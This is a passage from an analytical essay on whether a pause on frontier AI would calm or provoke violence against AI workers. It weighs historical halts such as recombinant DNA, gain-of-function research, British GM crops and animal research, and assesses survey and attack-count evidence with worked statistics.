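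No known study has repeated the survey with anger about AI, though enough people feel it to make one possible. Gallup found in March 2026 that 31 per cent of Generation Z felt angry about AI, up from 22 per cent, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*.

The researchers measured faith in government and did not compare campaign members with non-members, which is the main limit in applying their results to the dispute about a pause. Someone can campaign regularly and still think that officials don't listen. The results therefore support responsive policy, but they support campaigns only to the extent that campaigns convince members that officials listen. That may be difficult in the United States, where only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*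 (Abrams, 2026). A related paper, *From outrage to action*, found that efficacy also affects how anger relates to constructive political behaviour, which campaigners also hope to encourage.

### The Luddites

Campaigners and researchers often illustrate the outlet argument with the Luddites. An article for Australia's Lowy Institute says the Luddites first sought negotiation, regulation and protection from the new machines, and calls the machine-breaking that followed "collective bargaining by riot". According to Veilleux-Lepage, they destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of the 1811 campaign.

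The government responded mostly with force. It sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitting trade. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. If machine-breaking declined in those years, fear of execution explains it at least as well as any concession does. Veilleux-Lepage notes that violence over mechanisation seems to have receded where regulation and welfare arrived in later decades, though he says historians dispute the record. Those decades were not calm either, and HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* calls the Industrial Revolution one of the most violent economic transitions in modern history.

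The Luddite case supports the claim that failed petitions can lead to violence. It is weaker evidence that groups restrain people, because the Luddites used their good organisation and strong local support to break machines. They were also bargaining with employers who could end the dispute by paying more, whereas no employer could settle with a man who thinks AI will kill his family.

### South Africa after Sharpeville

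The African National Congress (ANC) opposed white rule for almost half a century with petitions, strikes and peaceful defiance of unjust laws before it turned to sabotage. On 21 March 1960, police at Sharpeville fired on a crowd protesting against laws that required black South Africans to carry passes, killing 69 people by the official count. A rival party, the Pan Africanist Congress, had called the protest, but the government banned both organisations within weeks. In May 1961, the government responded to a national strike with mass arrests and a show of military force. That December, the ANC's new armed wing, which Nelson Mandela had helped to found, began bombing government offices and electrical installations.

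The ANC's leaders took up explosives only after the state had outlawed their organisation. CSIS cited this order of events as a warning, and it fits the outlet argument very well.

At his trial in 1964, Nelson Mandela used a version of the outlet argument to justify planting bombs. He said that without responsible leadership people's anger would have broken out as terrorism, and that the leaders had chosen sabotage because it need not kill anyone. An organisation that can channel anger can channel it into violence if its leaders change their minds, so the safety of AI workers depends partly on how firmly campaign leaders reject violence.

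The comparison with AI is weak while opponents of AI can vote and protest, but it would be stronger if a government began treating peaceful campaigners as enemies. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has started to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential national security threat. That is far from a ban, but people monitored for attending a zoning meeting could reasonably wonder whether anyone wants to hear them.

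Both histories are biased evidence, because people remember them for the violence. Many movements have lost for decades and stayed peaceful, and a fair estimate of how often failure leads to violence would have to include them.

### Where the argument could fail

Bringing frightened people together may frighten them more. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who already agree tend to become more extreme after discussing a subject together. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how a grievance can become "collective, validated, actionable". A group may make its members more extreme or merely attract people who are extreme already, and the article says the difference doesn't matter for managing risk. But it does matter for deciding whether to discourage pause campaigns, because if they only attract such people, closing them would leave those people just as angry and with fewer peaceful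 friends.

They might also join a more dangerous group. In June 2026 the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. According to an affidavit that Abrams describes, one suspect had been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group that, among other things, objected to the amount of water data centres use. A group with a firm rule against violence is a safer place for such a person than a group without one.

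But to enforce that rule, a campaign must expel members who won't accept it, and so it loses its influence over them when they are most dangerous, as Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI showed. Expelled members may also form a more militant group. Britain's Animal Liberation Front grew out of a circle of activists who had disrupted hunts without violence, and other animal rights extremists later sent letter bombs to researchers. Veilleux-Lepage writes that intimidation drove some scientists out of their field. Large, lawful animal welfare charities existed throughout that period and did not prevent the violence, though there might have been more attackers without those charities.

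Campaigners may also raise hopes they can't meet because, as Abrams points out, democracy is slow. Even a movement that often wins disappoints some people. Opponents of data centres blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to a count cited by Veilleux-Lepage, but those successes elsewhere did not prevent the shooting in Indianapolis.

*Angry losers* reports two experiments, conducted around the American elections of 2022 and 2024, in which researchers reminded randomly chosen supporters of the losing side of their defeat in emotional terms. Reassuringly, this did not increase support for political violence. But people who lose an election know another one is coming. Someone who believes the next training run may end the world doesn't expect a second chance, and he might feel the same despair if companies resumed work after a temporary pause without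 having made their models safer.

Critics can also object that a concession soon after an attack rewards the attacker. Violence has sometimes worked. Veilleux-Lepage cites research finding that threshing machines spread more slowly in the English counties affected by the Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed them. Large crowds destroying equipment where they lived are different from one man with a firebomb. But if a government announced a pause the week after a firebombing, the next attacker might well think the first had caused it.

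Veilleux-Lepage argues that regulation need not be a concession to grievance. At the event that The National covered, he defended New York's temporary halt to data-centre building as a way to clarify who is accountable for the harm. His view is reasonable when legislators were considering a measure before any attack. Dropping such a measure because of an attack would also let the attacker decide policy. The outlet argument is harder for campaigners to use well, because "Pause AI, or frightened people will become violent" can sound like a threat even when the speaker means it as a warning. If a government accepted that argument as the main reason for a pause, it would encourage other movements to make the same prediction.

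### What the argument predicts

Critics of the campaigns expect violence to rise as frightening talk spreads. People who accept the outlet argument think the effect of that talk depends on whether listeners have something useful to do and believe it might work. If they are right, active members of peaceful campaigns should be less likely to attack anyone than people who are equally afraid of AI but only read about the danger. Moreno-Gama's case fits that prediction, but Kirchner's does not.

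The timing of attacks should also differ depending on which argument is right. If the outlet argument is right, the danger is highest after a visible defeat, such as a failed bill or an approved building permit. If the critics are right, it is highest after an alarming book, speech or resignation letter, whatever is happening in politics. The Indianapolis shooting followed a defeat, if the note at the scene reflects the motive. No such defeat is known to have come just before the attack on Altman's home.

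A survey like Turner's could include questions about AI. If the outlet argument is right, anger about AI should correlate with support for violence mainly among people who think the government ignores them on the subject. If that support comes from fear alone, the correlation should be about as strong among people who think the government listens.

The two sides would disagree most clearly if a pause took effect but the warnings stayed as strong as before. Advocates would expect fewer threats and attacks from people who fear extinction, while critics would expect little change as long as those people still heard that AI workers had nearly killed everyone.

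## What happens when contested work is actually halted?

Nobody has yet tried pausing frontier AI at every company that builds it, but scientists, cities and governments have halted other work that frightened people. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974. The United States stopped funding certain virus research in 2014, and Britain kept genetically modified (GM) crops off the market for about five years around the turn of the century. There was no known violence over the first two halts. In Britain, protesters destroyed more crops during the delay than before it.

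### Who might be angry, and when

Before a pause takes effect, people demand it while the work continues. At this stage, those who fear the work are angry that nobody has stopped it, and those who do it may resent the suggestion that they are reckless. AI politics has mostly been at this stage since the 2023 open letter.

When a halt is announced, people learn what it doesn't cover. In November 1999 British ministers extended the delay on commercial GM crops but planned more test fields. "We are not impressed," Harry Hadaway of the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, told the environmental news site edie (*Renewed attack on GM crops as UK extends trials*). People who had expected to profit were unhappy too. AgrEvo, a biotechnology company, had spent millions of pounds on the technology, and its communications manager admitted that the delay was a financial blow, according to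 a press report republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute.

Once a halt is in force, its supporters look for cheating, and they may see related work that continues as cheating. Researchers and investors lose time they had planned to use. A pause that let AI companies keep selling existing models would have little effect on most users, but investors could lose a lot of money.

The last stage is a breach or the end of the halt. If a company secretly resumes work, or a deadline passes and everyone resumes openly, people who trusted the pause may feel cheated, or despair if they think the danger is as great as ever. If the halt instead becomes permanent, those who lose their jobs or savings have reason to be angry.

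The debate about AI usually concerns attackers who want a halt. People who oppose one can also be violent, as some Americans were in 2022 when the Supreme Court was about to let states ban abortion.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe would escape and cause cancer or an untreatable infection. *Trust in Science* describes a July 1974 letter in the journal Science in which a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The other would join such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

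Many scientists protested against the voluntary recombinant DNA moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says it was "universally observed". It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The library's history mentions no threats or attacks.

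This halt was very successful, but very unlike a pause on frontier AI. Scientists in the field requested the halt, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and most of the public had no part in the dispute.

The public joined in two years later in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. In June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with the university for years, warned that scientists might make "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A residents' committee wrote that an accident could be worse than one with nuclear weapons, because death might be slow.

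People in Cambridge had therefore heard that a catastrophe might be coming, and knew who might cause it and where those people worked. Critics of AI campaigns think that combination is dangerous. The Crimson describes packed hearings and fierce arguments but no violence. The area was not especially peaceful, since the dispute over school desegregation in neighbouring Boston led to repeated assaults in the same years.

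In July the city council stopped recombinant DNA research for three months, and it later extended the halt by another three. It also set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. Meanwhile, scientists set up counters in the street and showed city representatives round their laboratories. In January 1977 the board unanimously approved the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The next month the council made almost all the board's recommendations law, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

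The end of this halt could have been dangerous, because experiments that people feared were about to start in one of the most crowded cities in the country. But some residents had helped to set the terms. The outlet argument fits this case better than any of the others. Fear of the research also faded because scientists found from experience, within a few years, that the dangers were minimal. If AI companies learn during a pause that their systems are as dangerous as people feared, an equally fair process might not calm anyone.

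Local rules remained after the moratorium ended, and ninety communities around Boston had passed them by 2024. Scheffler argues that biotechnology companies came to see such rules as an advantage, because the rules reduced the business risk from public opposition. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The accident threatened Biogen's plans to expand, and its president sampled water from sewer drains and answered pointed questions from city officials.

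### Virus research

In 2011 a government advisory board learned that two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They did not end the pause until a year after announcing it, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

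The United States government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents at its laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax. It stopped funding projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them. This is one kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The pause applied only to government research, and officials could make exceptions for urgently necessary work. They lifted it in December 2017, after setting up a new system for reviewing proposals, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

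Scientists had split into two camps by then. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. Both groups published statements, and there is no known attack on a virologist over the funding pause.

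Virologists received many threats after 2020, when large numbers of people came to suspect that gain-of-function research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The funding pause had ended more than two years earlier. The pandemic and the publicity about its origin probably endangered virologists more than the pause or its end did. AI companies already get that kind of publicity, so a frontier pause is unlikely to pass as quietly as the 2014 pause did.

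### Britain's GM crops

Britain is the only one of these places where a halt coincided with a rise in destructive protest. O'Brien (2021), in *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, found newspaper reports of 131 protests against GM crops and food between 1996 and 2016. People destroyed crops in 50 of them. The first attacks on crops came before the halt or in its first months.

The government negotiated the delay with the industry in two steps. In October 1998 they agreed that nobody would grow insect-resistant GM crops commercially for three years, or herbicide-tolerant ones for at least one year (Hansard, *Genetically Modified Organisms*, 1998). In November 1999 they agreed to rule out widespread planting until a programme of farm trials was complete (Hansard, 2001). The environment minister said this meant no commercial crops until at least the spring of 2003. Brown (1999) called it a victory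 for the environment lobby in The Guardian.

But ministers had rejected a full moratorium. They wanted to know how the crops would affect wildlife, so farmers planted them in 273 trials on 264 sites, according to Hansard (2004). The government published the locations. Protests of every kind were most frequent from 1999 to 2003, and O'Brien concludes that activists began destroying crops mainly because so many were now within reach.

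His explanation doesn't fit every part of the country. Lincolnshire and Norfolk together had 87 trial sites, yet he found only two attacks on crops in each county. He also thinks Britain's long history of damaging plants and trees in land disputes made the tactic acceptable to some country people. In the Devon town of Totnes, 1,500 people signed a letter supporting one of the attacks.

Some activists acted openly and accepted arrest. On 26 July 1999, 30 Greenpeace activists cut down GM maize at a farm in Norfolk. They included the organisation's executive director, Lord Melchett, who had written to the farmer asking for a meeting but received no reply. A jury later failed to agree on whether they had committed criminal damage. *Activists target remaining GM sites* (Farmers Weekly, 1999) reported that only four of the year's seven farm-scale trials were still intact afterwards. Most attacks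 were secret, however, and activists sometimes chose the wrong field. Also in July 1999, police arrested 43 people in Lincolnshire after protesters tore up maize that turned out not to be genetically modified.

Wrecking a trial could prolong the delay, because companies needed the trials to get a licence to grow the crop commercially. Opponents secretly destroyed six of 13 oilseed rape trials in the few weeks before 9 June 2001, and Vidal (2001) reported in *GM trials face delay as crops destroyed* that this might set back commercial growing by a year. But damage by protesters forced scientists to abandon only two of 74 fields planted in spring 2002, according to Hansard's *GM Crops*.

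A pause on frontier AI could create the same incentive. If the pause ends when independent evaluators judge new models to be safe, people who want it to continue would have a reason to disrupt the evaluators' work, and people who want it to end would have a reason to pressure them. Evaluators might then need as much protection as AI executives.

The attacks in Britain were mostly on plants, but scientists were also threatened and harassed. Sense About Science, an independent trust, gathered reports from ten institutes that did most of the country's field research. It counted 28 attacks on basic research trials between January 1999 and April 2003, and 52 on the government's farm trials, Times Higher Education reported. Almost half said they had received threats. Chris Leaver, head of plant sciences at Oxford, took his number out of the phone book to stop abusive calls. Michael Wilson, who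 ran a horticultural research organisation, once had to call the bomb squad to his home.

Those 80 attacks in little more than four years far exceed the 50 that O'Brien found in two decades of newspaper coverage. Journalists evidently missed many attacks, so his figures are a better guide to when the attacks peaked than to how many there were. Even the timing may partly reflect editors' interest in the subject.

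Attacks became rarer from about 2003. O'Brien thinks this was mainly because the government retreated from commercial GM farming, but he also notes that penalties had risen and trial sites were better protected. There was also less to destroy. By 2005 Rothamsted, Britain's leading centre for GM crop research, had not attempted a trial for 18 months. In a press report copied in GMWatch's *More about Extremists' protests halt GM crop trials*, its director said that every time, "extremists come along and dig up our plants".

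The hostility outlasted the delay. In 2012, protesters threatened to storm Rothamsted unless it stopped its GM wheat trial, and someone broke in and damaged the crop a week before the planned protest. In *How to eat an idea*, a Rothamsted scientist who had also witnessed the vandalism of the late 1990s described the threat as disturbing.

Public consultation didn't always prevent attacks either. In Colmar, France, researchers ran a trial of GM grapevines with guidance from a local group that included opponents of GM crops. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines anyway. The researchers concluded in *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* that a small part of the public would always refuse such a dialogue. A review board like the one in Cambridge might also fail to prevent attacks.

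### Animal research

No British or American government has imposed a general halt on animal experiments, and attacks on them went on for decades. The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, two loosely organised networks with overlapping members, carried out more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson without killing anyone, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. This figure includes attacks on businesses, such as a ski resort, as well as on laboratories.

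Partial halts to animal testing did little to calm the conflict over it in Britain. The government stopped allowing cosmetics tests on animals in 1998. A year later, activists began a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, and in 2001 masked men beat its managing director outside his home.

Two other halts followed intimidation. In January 2004 Cambridge University dropped its plan for a primate laboratory, partly because of the cost of guarding it. Campaigners then turned to an animal laboratory that Oxford was building. That July the building firm pulled out after its shareholders received threatening letters, and construction stopped for about 16 months. During the stoppage, arsonists burned down an Oxford college's boathouse.

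This episode supports the fear that a halt will encourage more attacks if it looks like a reward for intimidation. The activists had already made one university give up, so they had reason to think the same methods would work on another.

Policing seems to have done more than any halt to reduce this violence. HSToday attributes the decline in the United States to the government's crackdown on domestic terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including an FBI operation that ran from 2004 to 2008. In Britain, the violence also declined after Parliament created new offences and courts jailed the leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon.

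### Abortion clinics

Abortion was legal throughout the United States from 1973 to 2022. Its opponents called it the mass killing of children. Nearly all of them protested lawfully, but between 1993 and 2015 extremists killed 11 people, including doctors, receptionists and a security guard, in attacks on clinics and their staff.

The first killing, in March 1993, came nine months after the Supreme Court upheld the right to abortion and two months after a president who supported that right took office. The timing fits the outlet argument, because opponents of abortion had just suffered two political defeats. But people also bombed a series of clinics in 1984, even though President Ronald Reagan opposed abortion.

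In June 2022 the Supreme Court let states ban abortion, and many did, which halted contested work across much of the country. Some people who opposed the halt were violent. After a draft of the ruling leaked in May, someone firebombed the office of an anti-abortion group in Madison, Wisconsin. In June police arrested an armed person who had travelled to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's home intending to kill him. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, also reported more stalking and arson against providers in 2022, with a disproportionate rise in violence where abortion was still legal.

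The conflicts over animal research and abortion differed from the one over recombinant DNA in three ways. Opponents of recombinant DNA mostly feared an accident, which better precautions might prevent. Many opponents of animal experiments and abortion believed that the work itself killed innocent victims every day, so neither safety rules nor a six-month halt could satisfy them. Both conflicts also lasted for decades, which gave extremists time to form networks and make heroes of earlier attackers. Their targets were also easy to find, because clinics have to tell patients where they are and activists could follow the doctors home.

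Most people who want a pause on frontier AI are closer to the critics of recombinant DNA, since they want companies to make the work safe before it continues. Stop AI, which demands a permanent ban on superintelligence, has more in common with the animal rights and anti-abortion movements. But a listener's beliefs may matter more than a campaign's demands. Someone who has decided that AI researchers are murderers regards them much as anti-abortion extremists regarded doctors, even if he formed that opinion after reading about a six-month pause.

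### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted only part of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training it used to prepare its latest models for release. After another incident in September, it said it would pause much more of the work on its most capable models. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. Both companies were responding to security failures involving their own systems, not to the campaigns. They kept their products on sale, so the pauses gave people who already hated either company little reason to hate it less.

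There is no known comparison of threats to the two companies before and after these pauses. CSIS's review lists no further terrorist attacks, but such attacks were already so rare that their absence shows almost nothing about the pauses. Threats would be a better measure because they are more common, but the companies haven't published the monthly counts that would show a change.

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres, for up to a year, while officials write environmental standards. It covers proposed sites that could draw at least 50 megawatts and had not completed certain permit applications (Randolph 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). The state already had few data centres, according to the headline of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*,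 so few New Yorkers will have seen construction stop near their homes.

Some people thought the order went too far, and others thought it was too weak. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that "a one-year pause isn't the right approach" and that investment would go elsewhere (*New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). In June, before the order, the legislature had passed a bill with its own one-year moratorium, which would apply to data centres that use more than 20 megawatts (King, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). The bill had still not become law on 2 December, when Dalban reported on a rally in the state (*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Environmental advocates and many upstate residents wanted Hochul to sign the bill.

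People who found the moratorium too weak had a bill to support and a governor to lobby, the kind of outlet campaigners have in mind. There are no known reports of threats or violence in response to the order, and no known count of threats against New York officials that would show a change. Such a count could help test the outlet argument in disputes over data centres. Maine would be a natural comparison, because its governor vetoed a similar freeze in April. The results would be less informative about a frontier pause, which addresses different fears.

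### How far the comparison goes

The table compares the halts. It leaves out the abortion bans that followed the 2022 ruling because states adopted them at different times and on different terms.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Threats and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | About 7 months | None known |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Recombinant DNA research in the city | 6 months | None known |
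| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | Work to make H5N1 spread among mammals | About a year | None known |
| US virus research, 2014–17 | Federal funding for some gain-of-function projects | 3 years and 2 months | None known over the pause; threats to virologists after 2020 |
| British GM crops, around 1998–2003 | Commercial growing, while trials continued | About 5 years | Some crops destroyed early on; a peak during the delay, with threats to scientists; fewer attacks later |
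| Oxford animal laboratory, 2004–05 | Construction | About 16 months | Threats before; arson during |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Part of their training | Weeks for the summer pauses | No known comparison of threats before and after |
| New York data centres, from July 2026 | Permits for large new sites | Up to a year | No known reports of threats or violence over the order |

Eight halts are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways. The British delay lasted longer than the one in Cambridge, involved large companies, and left hundreds of crop trials in open fields. Any of those differences could explain why the British dispute was destructive and the Cambridge one was not.

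Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. People still discuss Asilomar because it ended well and the British trials because they went badly, while many halts that passed quietly have probably been forgotten. Exame reports that CSIS described the anti-nuclear protests of the Cold War as mostly peaceful, despite some property destruction. A comparison based on those protests would look more reassuring than one based on animal research.

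Governments also tend to act when a conflict is already severe. English Nature, the British government's wildlife adviser, later recalled that public concern about GM crops "was reaching fever pitch" by 1999. Many of the attacks that followed might have happened without the delay to commercial planting, and there might have been more if planting had gone ahead. Similarly, calm after a halt is weak evidence that the halt caused it, because anger that has peaked usually subsides whether or not the work stops.

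Even so, announcing a halt did not clearly provoke attacks in any of these cases. Violence continued mainly where the contested work or preparation for it continued, such as at the British test fields and in American states where abortion was still legal. A frontier pause would stop training runs but leave the companies open, so some hostility to them would probably continue.

The historical cases are least helpful for predicting what happens when a pause ends. Recombinant DNA research resumed in Cambridge without known violence, but residents had helped write the rules for it. American funding for gain-of-function research also resumed quietly, when few people outside the field were paying attention. None of these cases involved a famous pause that ended while many people still expected the work to kill them.

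## What do surveys show, and what evidence would settle the question?

No earlier halt closely resembles a pause on frontier AI, so some of the evidence has to come from surveys of what people think now. The most relevant finding, which GNET cited, is that Americans' fear of technology is associated with their support for political violence. It comes from a 2026 article in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, whose authors called the association robust. That usually means the result survives changes to the analysis, but the association could still be small.

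The finding also covers technology in general. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff built a scale from attitudes to social media, AI and modern life, and tested it on two samples of Americans. The three attitudes tended to occur together. People who scored high on the scale were more likely to support contentious action against technology companies, a term that can include lawful protest. If dislike of AI usually comes with dislike of modern life, a link between fear of technology and violence may have nothing to do with extinction warnings.

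Many other attitudes predict support for violence. In a 2023 survey, people who strongly endorsed any of seven kinds of hatred or fear of other people, including racism and antisemitism, were more likely to think political violence is justified (UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*). Armaly and Enders concluded in *Who Supports Political Violence* that feeling like a victim of unjust treatment, accurately or not, is central to such support. In another survey, of more than 1,300 people, fear of social and demographic change helped explain why populists were more tolerant of violence (*Populism and Support for Political Violence in the United States*).

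Believing that the world is against them might lead some people both to fear technology and to approve of violence. To test whether fear of AI itself matters, researchers would have to compare people who feel equally wronged but differ in how much they fear AI. Even then, they would not know whether a pause campaign contributed to that fear, since people also learn to fear AI from films, news reports and AI executives.

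### Has support for violence grown?

Americans' support for political violence seems to have fallen in 2026. It should have risen if frightening talk about AI were making them more tolerant of violence in general. Researchers at the University of California, Davis have surveyed Americans about political violence since 2022. Their latest preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is titled "Decreased support for political violence in the United States in mid-2026", according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reported that support for political violence and willingness to take part in it were largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025 among more than 8,000 adults, though the share who thought violence justified in at least some circumstances rose slightly.

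These surveys measure support for political violence in general. Tolerance of attacks on AI workers could have risen while tolerance of other violence fell, and overall support might have fallen further without the year's warnings about AI. But the mid-2026 result makes it less likely that those warnings had a large effect on support for political violence in general.

The Davis researchers also followed individuals from 2022 to 2023. Support for violence fell among 19.9 per cent of respondents, rose among 14.2 per cent and stayed the same among the rest. People who said "I gave up on politics" were more likely to have become more supportive. This fits the outlet argument, but giving up on politics may also have been a symptom of some other trouble that made violence seem more acceptable. Critics and campaigners worry most about people who had already said in 2022 that violence was usually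 or always justified for some political aim, and no life event was associated with a change in support among that group.

No known poll has measured Americans' approval of attacks on AI companies or their staff. *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) uses a YouGov survey of 1,115 citizens, taken about two weeks after the firebombing at Sam Altman's home, but the survey covered violence in general. The closest is a 2025 poll by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism. Its researchers reported in City Journal's *Why Progressives Increasingly Support Violence* that 31 per cent of Americans thought murdering Elon Musk would be at least somewhat justified, and 40 per cent thought it at least somewhat acceptable to destroy a Tesla dealership. Musk runs an AI company, but that year's protests against him were about his role in government.

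Comments on social media are a poor substitute for polls. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house*, found that comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly praised the attack, with remarks such as "Based do it again". People who comment on such posts are unusual, and nobody knows how many were joking. The Soufan Center (2026), which researches security threats, described the volume of supportive messages as limited but notable, and much smaller than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

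### Vague questions

Poll results on political violence vary widely with the wording of the question. In September 2025 YouGov asked 2,974 American adults whether citizens are ever justified in resorting to violence for political goals (*Do you think it is ever justified for citizens to resort to*, 2025). Ten per cent said yes and 78 per cent said never. That autumn the Harvard Youth Poll (2025) found that 39 per cent of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of several situations. They most often chose a government that violates individual rights, at 28 per cent, and those who did may have been imagining a dictatorship.

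Some survey questions don't measure approval of violence. *Support for Political Violence Among Americans* (McCaffree and Saide, 2025) asked people whether they agreed that "Violence is often necessary to create social change". A pacifist who had read about the American Civil War could agree with that as a claim about history.

People also understand the word "force" in different ways. In a preliminary study on the research site rkennedy01, about 33 per cent of Democrats supported the use of force to remove President Trump. In Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence*, an AI interviewer asked respondents to explain such answers, and many had understood force as legal action or as military involvement without violence.

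Support for violence is usually lower when a question names a particular act. In PRRI's *Americans Point to Political Leaders Failing to Condemn Their Followers’ Violent Rhetoric*, 7 per cent of Americans said it could be justified for people who shared their beliefs to destroy property, and 5 per cent said the same of killing a political opponent. A poll about AI should therefore name an act and its target, such as setting fire to an empty office or injuring a security guard, because some respondents will otherwise be thinking of a noisy protest.

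### Careless answers

Some people click through online surveys without reading the questions. Because genuine support for killing is rare, even a few random answers can inflate estimates of it. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood and colleagues criticised existing surveys for both careless answers and ambiguous questions.

The answer scale can further inflate measured support. In a later poll by the Network Contagion researchers, people rated violence against Trump and another public figure from zero to six, according to Fox News. If researchers count every answer above zero as at least some support, a person who picks a number at random has a six in seven chance of being counted as a supporter.

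Careless answers can also create an association between fear and support for violence where none exists. In a hypothetical survey, 10,000 people answer two yes-or-no questions about whether they are very afraid of technology and whether violence is justified. Of these, 9,500 answer honestly. A tenth of the honest respondents are very afraid, and 2 per cent of both the afraid and the unafraid support violence. The other 500 people click at random.

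| Invented example | Very afraid | Not very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Honest respondents | 950 | 8,550 |
| Honest supporters of violence | 19 | 171 |
| Random clickers | 250 | 250 |
| Random clickers who choose "justified" | 125 | 125 |
| Apparent support for violence | 144 of 1,200 (12%) | 296 of 8,800 (3.4%) |

Support for violence appears to be 4.4 per cent overall, more than twice the true figure. Frightened people also appear more than three times as likely as others to support violence, although fear does not affect support among honest respondents.

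The false association would disappear if about half the honest respondents were afraid, because the random clickers would then split between afraid and unafraid in the same proportions as everyone else. How much this problem affects a real study depends on how many respondents the researchers count as fearful and how well they identify the inattentive ones.

### From approval to attack

Fear of AI is common. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reported that 51.9 per cent of American adults in Chapman University's 2026 survey feared that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7 per cent the economy. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the fieldwork ran from 7 to 21 April, a period that included the firebombing. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11*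 (2025) had already found 49.2 per cent afraid of AI replacing workers. None of these questions was about extinction.

Far fewer people would approve of an attack, and hardly any of those would carry one out. Suppose that 3 per cent of American adults approved of violence against people who build AI, and that two of those who approved attacked someone each year. The United States has about 267 million adults, so about 8 million would approve, and about one in four million of them would attack someone in a given year.

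Suppose a campaign doubled approval of violence from 3 to 6 per cent. Attacks would rise from two a year to four if the new supporters were as dangerous as the old ones, but might not rise at all if the new supporters approved only mildly. A campaign could also leave approval at 3 per cent but double the danger from those who already approved, and no opinion poll would reveal it. Surveys can therefore help test whether campaigns make people more accepting of violence, but they can't measure the danger to AI workers.

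### How much can two attacks show?

Attacks themselves would be better evidence, but CSIS found only two in the United States. We can treat these as one year's total. If attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, so with an average of λ attacks a year, the chance of exactly *k* in a given year is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of averages that fit reasonably well with a count of two. At its lower end, a year with two or more attacks would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

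1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.24

At its upper end, a year with two or fewer attacks would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.2

The true rate could be about one attack every four years or about seven every year. One bad year would not settle much either, because even if the average stayed at two a year, about one year in seven would have four or more attacks.

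If a pause campaign doubled the average number of attacks from two a year to four, and researchers counted attacks over equal periods before and after it began, they would expect two-thirds of the attacks to fall in the second period. They would have to distinguish that share from the half they would expect if the campaign had no effect.

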